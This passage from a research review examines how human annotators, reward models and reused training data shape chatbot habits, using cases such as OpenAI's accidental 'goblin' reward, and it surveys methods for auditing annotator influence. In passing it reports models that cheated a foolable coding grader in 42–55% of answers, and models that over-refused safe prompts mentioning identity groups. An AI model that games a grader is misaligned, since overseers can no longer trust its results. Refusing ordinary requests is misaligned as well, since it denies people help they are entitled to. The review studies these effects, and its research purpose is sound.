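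*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared Llama 2's opinions with those of people in seven countries, using 245 survey questions. The base version agreed with Nigerians slightly more than with Americans, by 2.5 percentage points, while the chat version agreed with Americans more, by 3.5 points. This shift runs in the opposite direction from the supposed Nigerian style, which makes a general Nigerian imprint less likely. It does not refute Chooi, who studied style, because annotators could follow Meta's rules about content and still prefer formal English.

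Ryan and colleagues found the same shift towards American opinions in three other chatbots, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, whose preference labels came from GPT-4. A model can therefore shift this way without being trained on human preference labels, although GPT-4 might have passed on preferences it learned from people.

They also examined the reward model used to train Starling. It ranked countries much as Americans do, correlating at 0.93 with a 2017 opinion poll. But the chatbot trained with it did not adopt this ranking and stayed close to other models built on the same base. Ryan and colleagues think the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the reward model's preferences had no chance to affect the chatbot. Finding annotators' attitudes in a reward model would therefore not by itself show that the chatbot had adopted them.

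Research on newer models suggests that their political leanings may have other explanations. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models with public training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88), and most base models already showed the pattern.

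A correlation across eight issues does not prove that the data caused the stances. If environmental protection is popular with the public, it will be popular in web text and among annotators too. But the pattern in the base models shows that a chatbot can lean left without learning it from annotators, so the resemblance between OpenAI's models and its contractors is weaker evidence that the contractors influenced the models.

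The loss of variety also persists in newer models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 answer economic questions as members of groups such as Republicans or people with high incomes. The base models came closer to the real spread of answers. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their true size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Yet when the researchers asked directly how a group's answers would be distributed, the post-trained models were generally more accurate. They had evidently learned the range of opinion but did not reproduce it when answering as a member of a group.

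Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI trained these models separately, so the narrowing is probably a common effect of post-training rather than the influence of one group of annotators. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not tell which stage of post-training causes it. If post-trained models exaggerate group differences, a chatbot asked to write in a dialect might also produce a caricature of it, so asking would be a poor test of what annotators had taught it.

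### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Chooi's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts each base model's gap from its chat version's gap, which removes most of the effect of pretraining. The remainder shows the effect of losing Nigerian annotators only if post-training would otherwise have changed both models equally. The two models also differed in several other ways.

| | Llama 2 chat | Llama 3.1 chat |
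|---|---|---|
| Nigerian annotators | Possible, not confirmed | Less likely, though old labels may remain in use |
| Example answers | Many written by people and edited by content managers | More text from Meta's own models |
| Preference training | PPO | DPO |
| Model size in the comparison | 13 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |

Meta may also have changed its instructions to annotators. The training method matters too, because Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO and DPO can produce models with different political stances from identical preference data. The difference of 0.0049 combines all these effects with chance, and the comparison can't separate them. If a request for a more casual tone accounted for 0.006, for example, the change of annotators could have had a small effect in the opposite direction.

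Comparing a base model with its chatbot can show that a habit arose in post-training, as Juzek and Ward did for "underscore". Researchers can narrow the source down further if the developer also releases the model as it was after SFT. Ryan and colleagues did this with Mistral, testing how well models follow conversations in different kinds of English. SFT on one dataset raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian, and later preference training changed accuracy much less. Most of the new advantage for American English therefore came from the example answers used in SFT. Ryan and colleagues could not do the same for Llama 2, because Meta has not released the intermediate version.

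Before-and-after comparisons can also rule out explanations. If chatbots said "delve" only because Nigerians were currently labelling their data, the word should have become rarer in Llama 3.1, and Chooi's counts show no sign of a decline. The conjecture could still be true in another form, since Llama 3.1 might have picked up the word from old labels or from text by other chatbots. But then comparing models from before and after the withdrawal would no longer be a good way to test it.

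The Remotasks closure offers a better test than the one Chooi ran. Kenyans also lost access, while workers in the Philippines did not, and the International Corpus of English covers both countries. Chooi suggests checking whether Llama moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English, and adding New Zealand, where few annotators are likely to live. A general change in formality would probably affect the distance to all of these varieties, so a change confined to the countries that lost access would be much harder to explain without the annotators, especially if it did not appear in models from a developer that did not use Remotasks.

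Only an experiment could hold everything except the annotators' English fixed. Chooi proposes giving identical base models the same SFT, then training each on preferences from a community that speaks a different kind of English. Both groups of annotators would need the same instructions and the same pairs of answers, including pairs whose answers differ in features such as contractions.

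## A developer's account: how a rewarded habit passed from one model to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company accidentally rewarded one version of ChatGPT for mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, and how the habit turned up in a later version. OpenAI can see the rewards and training data behind its models, while outsiders can only compare the released versions. The report is probably the most detailed public account of inheritance between chatbots, although it does not mention annotators.

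### How OpenAI found the cause

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and it did not find the increases alarming at the time.

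The words became much more common with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a complaint on the forum Hacker News, a user quotes ChatGPT as writing "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

OpenAI then found that the words clustered in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. In Nerdy's system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, OpenAI told the model to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

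The prompt included an instruction to be playful but none to mention goblins, so OpenAI looked for a cause in reinforcement learning. It compared answers the model had written to the same task during training, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with higher scores for these words in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of answer, it would favour these words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1% of the time.

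OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were. The comparison also does not show whether the words themselves raised the scores, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Either way, the model would learn to use the words more often, since training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise its score.

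### How the habit spread to other prompts

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt.

Two rates can grow by the same proportion but by very different amounts. Suppose that goblin mentions rose from 20 to 40 per hundred Nerdy answers, and from 0.25 to 0.5 per hundred other answers. Both rates would have doubled, but few people using the ordinary chatbot would have noticed. They would still have seen about a third of the additional mentions, because they received 39 of every 40 answers.

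The increase was less even across released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional. The habit spread most to personalities whose names suggest a manner similar to Nerdy's.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) based an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* on this case. They had a language model write answers that always included "goblin", trained small models to imitate those answers under one system prompt, and tested them under that prompt and others. A Llama model trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" used the word in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. A model trained under a playful-mentor prompt used the word mostly under that prompt, with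 a gap of 62 percentage points between it and the others.

Zhao and colleagues think that a generic prompt evokes the model's default manner, which influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a generic prompt therefore changes the model everywhere, while training under a distinctive prompt has a narrower effect. On this theory, the Nerdy reward should have had mostly local effects. The result may have differed from this prediction because OpenAI used reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

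Another possibility is that ChatGPT already had a slight tendency to mention creatures. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) dates it to GPT-4o, but this is based on one person's old chats, some of which may have used another model. Ace Linguist at first took the habit for an imitation of humour on Tumblr, a social network where people call themselves goblins.

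Earlier training can affect how far a later lesson spreads beyond one personality. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The sycophancy spread more evenly than in models without the goblin training: the gap between the training prompt and elsewhere averaged 7 points, compared with 21.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

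OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. They became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

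OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses answers written by the model as SFT examples.
5. Imitating those examples makes the word more likely still.

In a simplified calculation of how the rewards and the reused answers work together, an older model's answers make up half of each new model's SFT data, and the other half contains no creature words. Each new model starts out using the words as often as they appear in its SFT data, and any reward then multiplies the odds of using them.

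| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for creature words | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Reward doubles the odds | 8% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Reward triples the odds | 8% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Reward triples the odds, but a filter removes 90% of the affected examples | 8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Without a reward, new data dilutes the habit, making it half as common with each model. A reward that doubles the odds of the habit almost cancels the dilution, and a stronger reward makes the habit more common.

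OpenAI has not shown which part of the loop caused the increase in GPT-5.5. The company began training that model before it had found the source of the goblins, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. It does not report training a copy of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, which would have separated the effect of imitation from that of the reward. The examples in the SFT data make inheritance likely, but how much they contributed is unknown.

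### The repair and later models

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them, but too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the habit when they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, so OpenAI added an instruction there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bars the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's query clearly calls for it.

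Such an instruction hides a habit without removing it from the model, so someone who tested only the finished product could conclude that the habit had gone. OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction. Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, used no such instruction and said it saw the same increase in creature words across GPT models in its own traffic.

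Simple tests can miss the habit even when no instruction suppresses it. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking several GPT models, ten times each, for a creature beginning with G. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. None of the three mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post treats these results as evidence against an origin in RLHF, on the grounds that a habit learned that way should appear in such tests. OpenAI's account suggests otherwise, because its reward favoured creature words in playful answers to ordinary tasks, and the habit need not extend to questions about creatures.

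No published count of creature words seems to cover the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests a prompt listing stock phrases for the model to avoid, including "delve", "foster" and "leverage" but no creatures. The absence of creatures is consistent with a successful repair, but the list is only prompting advice. OpenAI could have included "delve" because the model still overuses it or because readers dislike it.

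### Whose taste was it?

Before OpenAI published its explanation, several people guessed that annotators were responsible. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought that "a couple of the RLHF raters must have been really into it" and that training had exaggerated their approval. Amanda Askell hoped that the labellers just loved goblins. A commenter below the post linked to OpenAI's report and said Alexander was right.

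OpenAI's report supports only part of Alexander's guess. Training did exaggerate a preference, but OpenAI does not say that any annotator held it, or how it calculated the Nerdy reward. If the company fitted a reward model to people's choices, the preference could have come from a few enthusiastic raters. If a language model scored each answer against a description of the personality, the preference would have come from that model, and perhaps from the people who labelled its training data. Or the staff who designed the personality may have asked for a style that naturally includes goblins. In that case the habit would not be a trace of the annotators, because different ones would have produced it too.

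The case does establish a route that an annotator's preference could take. A very small preference would be enough to keep a word in circulation. Under the idealised assumptions of the earlier examples, with β at 0.1, labels that favour creature words 51.7% of the time would double the odds of the model using them. In the table above, that almost offsets the halving caused by new data. However, such labels would have to influence every new model, either because the developer reused them or because later annotators shared the taste.

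### Old preference labels in new models

Reusing old labels is the most direct way to carry annotators' choices into a new model. Anthropic published its helpful-and-harmless comparisons in 2022, and other developers could then train on them. Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data combined with its own labels. Some of Llama 2's caution may therefore come from Anthropic's crowdworkers, many of them Americans on MTurk. This also makes it harder to attribute Llama 2's character to annotators in a particular country.

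Bhatia and colleagues were still using the same dataset in 2025, together with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had judged other models' answers. UltraFeedback also supplied preference labels for Zephyr and Tülu 2, two of the open chatbots whose opinions Ryan and colleagues compared. Each time a dataset is reused, the original judgements can influence another model, even if the annotators have since left or GPT-4's successors would choose differently.

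Bhatia and colleagues come closest to measuring what models pick up from these datasets. They found little effect on political stances, but did not measure style or compare the original labels with new ones.

### Old answers in new training data

The best-measured route is imitation of an older model's answers. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, neutrality about immigration passed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to another developer's models. It is unknown whether that neutrality began with OpenAI's annotators, its instructions or GPT-3.5's pretraining.

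Older assistants also influence pretraining, which makes their effects harder to recognise. For example, Alibaba says in its report on Qwen2.5, which Gupta and colleagues cite, that older Qwen assistants helped filter the pretraining data and wrote some of it.

An assistant used to filter text can pass on a preference without adding any machine-written text. Suppose half the web pages in a collection are formal and half are informal. If the assistant rejects 10% of the formal pages and 30% of the informal ones, the formal share rises from 50% to about 56%. People could have written every remaining page, so a search for chatbot prose would find nothing.

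Like a tuned chatbot, the Qwen2.5 base model often gives in to misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues also compared the internal activity of base and tuned models in five families, using the pattern that separates giving in from resisting in each model. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity was 0.19 for Qwen and between 0.04 and 0.10 for the other four families.

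But after controlling for the questions themselves, the researchers found no significant signal of the cue inside Qwen's base model, although they found a weak one in three of the other four. Qwen's base model could have picked up its habit from a filter, synthetic text or something unrelated to older assistants. Testing this would require two base models, one trained on data that a tuned model had filtered or written and one on data that no such model had touched.

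### Labels from models, and words from the web

When a language model judges answers for a new model's training, it can pass on preferences it learned from people. The judges used for Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from companies that had trained earlier assistants on human labels. Magistrali and colleagues passed a bias from a judge to another model through labels alone, but they had deliberately given the judge that bias. Nobody seems to have traced a preference from human annotators to a judge and then to a model trained on the judge's labels.

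Chatbot text also reaches later models through the web, because people publish it and developers collect web pages for pretraining. The rise of "delves" in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release is one documented example. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that a small share of pretraining text can matter, but the documents they added described how AI systems behave, and the result may not extend to slightly more frequent use of certain words.

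People can also pick up words from models. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. The researchers compared the words' frequency with an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT, and concluded that the chatbot had caused the increase. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted a chatbot's words after a brief conversation and kept using them after a distracting task.

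Annotators may also pick up such words, in which case even newly collected labels could favour an old chatbot's vocabulary. Or annotators might reject the words as a sign of AI, as some of Juzek and Ward's participants may have done with "delve". Yakura and colleagues measured changes in people's language, so their results do not show whether the words returned to a later model.

### What weakens inheritance

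Fresh data dilutes an old habit. In the simplified calculation, a developer that took only a tenth of its SFT examples from the older model would cut the rate of creature words to a tenth of its previous level with each new model, as long as nothing rewarded those words. New preference labels help reduce the habit only if they relate to it.

Filtering works well for specific words, but less well for tone. Even filtering the creature words took some judgement, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Searching for words like "goblin" would not find a habit of sounding overconfident, and no filter on the wording of answers will catch a bias in the choice between them.

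A developer can also remove the reward that caused the habit. This stops the habit from growing but does not reverse it, because a reward that is neutral between two answers does not change how likely the model is to give one over the other. To reduce the habit, the developer must train on examples without it or reward answers that avoid it.

Annotators' tastes have less influence on tasks with automatic checks, because a program that tests code doesn't score style, so it also doesn't discourage a habit the model already has. A test that checks whether a program runs will pass a correct solution even if the explanation mentions a gremlin, and OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins in a coding tool.

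Developers may also be able to prevent a new habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that kept the answers a model gave without a system prompt close to its answers before training. Alternatively, they mixed some of its original answers into the training data, a method called replay. The table shows how often models trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" then used the word "goblin".

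| Training method | Llama, same prompt | Llama, other prompts | Qwen, same prompt | Qwen, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| With replay | 64.7% | 5.4% | 62.7% | 4.0% |

Both methods almost entirely confined the habit to its training prompt. A similar penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could fool. The model cheated in 42–55% of answers after ordinary training, depending on the prompt, but in at most 0.2% after training with the penalty, which kept most of the gain in accuracy. The cheating disappeared even under the training prompt, perhaps because the penalty made the model less likely to discover how to fool the grader.

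Such a penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, including habits it has inherited. If OpenAI had applied it to a model whose ordinary answers already mentioned goblins, the penalty would have helped preserve the habit.

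## Methods for auditing annotator effects

Developers and outside researchers can look for annotators' influence in individual labels, in the kinds of responses a whole dataset favors, or in a trained model's behavior. Each check needs different records, and a difference in the labels may not carry over to the model. The most informative audit would train a separate chatbot on the labels from each of two annotator pools, then compare both the labels and the chatbots.

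### Agreement, repetition and individual taste

The simplest audit measures how often two annotators who judge the same pair choose the same answer. Kappa corrects this figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors gives a kappa of 0.46, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives 0.26. A low kappa can indicate unclear instructions or hard comparisons. A high kappa does not rule out bias, because annotators who all like cheerful openings will agree with each other, and the model will learn to be cheerful.

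Comparing agreement within groups with agreement between them is more informative. Suppose pairs of younger annotators agree 70% of the time, and so do pairs of older annotators, but mixed pairs agree only 60% of the time. The two groups then probably apply different standards. If all three figures are 60%, the disagreement mostly reflects differences between individuals rather than between age groups.

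To measure how much disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves, an auditor needs annotator identifiers and some pairs that each person judges twice, far enough apart to forget the first choice. If a person slips with probability e each time, the two choices will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who changes 18% of their choices therefore slips in about 10% of judgements.

The auditor can also reword an item, or swap the positions of the two answers to find annotators who tend to pick whichever is on the left. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of annotators scored prompts inconsistently when only the wording differed. The researchers note that most widely used preference datasets repeat too few items for such checks, and suggest that even a small repeated subset would help.

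Having annotators label the same items again cannot reveal an annotator who consistently applies an unintended criterion. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may repeat their own labels every time. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and tests of differential item functioning, which look for items on which otherwise similar groups diverge. If two groups agree about most advice but not about advice to the bereaved, they may be interpreting "helpful" differently in those cases.

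Annotator identifiers also let auditors check whether prolific workers skew the results. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators supply 80% of the labels and choose the longer answer 60% of the time, while everyone else chooses it half the time. The longer answer wins 58% of all comparisons but only 52% if each annotator counts equally, a six-point gap caused by the prolific annotators' larger share of the labels.

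A statistical model can estimate each person's taste for a feature while holding other features constant. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used this one:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a + b × difference in the feature + c × difference in length)

The coefficient b varies from person to person, and its standard deviation measures how much annotators differ. In the Community Alignment data, they differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Lists were more popular overall, but the model estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

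A developer could compare these coefficients with its payroll records. If annotators on piece rates liked lists more than those on hourly pay did, that would be a reason to investigate, though not proof that pay was the cause.

### What a dataset rewards

Labels also depend on which answers annotators had to choose between. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data partly by reading it. They used 400 conversations to define categories, then sorted about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of these. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative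 was worse.

These figures are weak evidence of the crowdworkers' taste, since anyone shown two harmful answers had to pick one. The crowdworkers had more freedom when they wrote the prompts. Anthropic had not defined harm, and some crowdworkers tried to make the model discuss violent crime while others asked about alphabet soup. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in prompts from the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in prompts from the helpfulness data.

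To test whether this imbalance affected models, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They then counted refusals.

| Model | Safe prompts, helpfulness data | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, filtered data | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, filtered data |
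|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those with the word "older". Filtering reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but it reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so the models may have learned to refuse less because they saw fewer refusals. Removing the same number of conversations at random would help to test this. The refusal count relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it included apologies for not understanding the question.

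Reading thousands of conversations is slow, and auditors may notice only what they expect. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses language models to derive a short list of written principles that could explain the recorded choices. AI annotators then apply the principles to the pairs to test how well the principles reproduce the labels. A person can inspect the list for bias. If "choose the more confident answer" reproduced many of the labels, for example, a developer would want to know whether those answers were also more accurate.

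Movva and colleagues start instead from the differences between answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 features.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model tests the description on other pairs.
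3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

They applied this to seven datasets and found conflicting preferences. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, but Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred refusals to answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in Anthropic's data. A developer that mixes such datasets may be training on preferences that partly cancel out.

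Auditors need to check the descriptions against the pairs. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. An auditor who read only the description might have mistaken a dislike of irrelevant material for a political view.

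The method can also miss effects of expertise. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers in the first step probably do not capture correctness. An audit of this kind could find that lawyers prefer shorter answers than general annotators do, but it would probably miss the invented cases that only the lawyers noticed. Movva and colleagues' features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

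To test whether a feature affects training, Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 Arena labels that most strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Its other scores did not change significantly. They also report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed Arena users' dislike of refusals.

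### Testing reward models and tracing their preferences

An auditor with access to a reward model can test it with matched pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. The auditor might add a cheerful opening to 500 answers, score both versions of each, and average the differences. As in the earlier example, an average gap of 0.16 means a 54% preference for the cheerful version. OpenAI found its goblin-friendly reward with a looser comparison, between different answers to the same task.

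Edits can make an answer clumsy, so the auditor should also delete cheerful openings from answers that already have them. If adding a cheerful opening raises the score and deleting one lowers it, the reward model probably rewards cheerfulness. If both edits lower the score, it may just be penalising awkward text. For a model trained with DPO, the auditor can compute the scores from the trained and reference models' probabilities.

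A preference in the reward model could still come from pretraining. To find the labels responsible, an auditor could retrain the model without each label in turn, but a dataset of 100,000 labels would need 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence of a label = −(gradient of test error) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's error)

A gradient measures how an error would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. H, the Hessian, measures how the gradients of the training error change, and so how far the parameters would move if the label had more weight. A positive influence means giving the label more weight would make the model do worse on the test set.

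In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and used a test set in which the better answer was also concise. Influence functions ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods.

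They then applied it to Anthropic's original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged another 38 of the suspicious labels to be right and 15 to be ties, so automatically reversing all 100 would have introduced almost as many errors as it corrected.

Which labels look suspicious depends on the choice of test set. If the test set favours concise answers, a label that prefers a long answer will look harmful even when the annotator had a good reason for it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts the influence calculation to DPO, which has no separate reward model. With or without a reward model, the estimates need to be confirmed by retraining, because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only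 weakly matched the effect of removing or reweighting data.

### Comparing checkpoints

Juzek and Ward compared base models with assistant models, a comparison that spans all of post-training. Comparing a model just before and just after preference training shows more precisely when a behavior arose. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After preference training with DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included an instruction about format or style.

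To trace the change, they recorded how the earlier model's internal activity differed between the old refusals and the new compliant answers, then looked for training pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in the same way. When they removed the 30,000 closest matches from about 378,000 pairs and repeated the training, harmful answers fell by 63%. When they instead kept those pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers, harmful answers fell by 78%.

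Language models generated this data, so the result is not a trace of human annotators. But the researchers also grouped the data by the model that generated it, and excluding the data from four of the 20 models reduced harmful answers by 84%. A developer that kept annotator identifiers could similarly exclude the labels from one contractor's workforce and retrain.

Other habits may not come from a small set of examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 example answers and removed the 10% or 25% that various methods identified as the source of a habit. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not make the model use less bold. Training on coding problems alone still produced all the habits except refusal, though some were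 weaker.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to imitate assistants before this stage, and that almost any assistant-like training brings out the whole character. Refusal was the main habit they could filter out and the one Goodfire had traced. Both results come from a single family of models, and Rosser and Lee used SFT examples rather than preference labels. Still, failing to trace a chatbot's tone to particular labels does not show that annotators had no influence, because their influence may be spread thinly over many labels.

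Goodfire has since tried to predict what DPO will teach a model before training. In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the company, which sells the tool it describes, reports that its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned. As a test, it planted references to goblins in preference data, which made a model mention goblins in about half its answers. Its method found and removed the cause. In an existing dataset, Goodfire also found pairs that taught models to supply more links, nearly all of them invented, and its remedies only partly corrected this.

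### An audit with two pools

All of these methods use existing labels, so they cannot show what other annotators would have chosen. An auditor who wants to know that needs two pools of annotators to judge the same response pairs.

To test whether piece rates make a chatbot wordier, an auditor could recruit people through one advertisement and randomly assign each to piece rates or hourly pay. Both pools work during the same weeks, with the same instructions and software. Each person receives a random selection from the same set of answer pairs, with the answers in random positions. The longer answer adds useful information in some pairs and only padding in others. If the piece-rate pool chooses the padded answers more often, the pay scheme is the likely cause.

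An audit of annotator background has to sample people at random from each group, so a difference between the groups would show that the choice of group matters, but not why.

The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the difference. To compare one pool's preference with an even split, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.25 is p × (1 − p) when the preference rate p is near 50%. Juzek and Ward found a preference of 52.4% for overused words, so d is 0.024 and n is about 3,400. Comparing two pools whose preferences differ by 2.4 points requires twice as many ratings from each pool, or about 6,800, because both estimates are uncertain.

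Those figures assume independent ratings. Juzek and Ward collected many ratings per person on only 30 pairs, which roughly doubled their standard error. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so the table's last column multiplies the figures by four.

| Difference between pools | Independent ratings per pool | Ratings per pool with similar clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points | 6,800 | 27,000 |
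| 5 points | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 8 points | 610 | 2,500 |
| 10 points | 390 | 1,600 |

At a dollar a label, the audit in the first row would cost at least $54,000 for both pools. Using more pairs and fewer ratings per person would reduce the number of labels needed, as would giving both pools the same pairs, since an answer that is plainly better will win in both. A difference this small can be worth finding because, under the idealised assumptions of the earlier examples, with β at 0.1, a preference of 52.4% would multiply the odds of a feature by 2.6.

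The auditor next splits each pool at random into two halves and fits a reward model to each half, starting all four from the same parameters. The auditor then uses each reward model to train a copy of the same SFT checkpoint, with the same β and number of steps. Comparing the two halves of a pool shows how much the results vary when the pay scheme stays the same. The table gives two invented outcomes, measured in average words per answer.

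| | Piece rate, first half | Piece rate, second half | Hourly, first half | Hourly, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay probably matters | 310 | 300 | 250 | 240 |
| No clear effect of pay | 310 | 250 | 300 | 240 |

In the first outcome, the pools differ by 60 words on average and the halves of each pool by only 10. In the second, the pools differ by 10 words and the halves by 60, so the particular people in each half, or chance in training, matter more than how the auditor paid them. Because two models per pool is a small sample, the auditor should repeat the split several times.

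Measuring the labels, the reward models and the chatbots separately shows where an effect stops. If the labels differ but the reward models do not, the reward models may have learned to reward some other feature of the preferred answers, such as formatting. If the reward models differ but the chatbots do not, the preference may not have been relevant to any of the training prompts, as Ryan and colleagues suspected with Starling.

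### What outsiders can do

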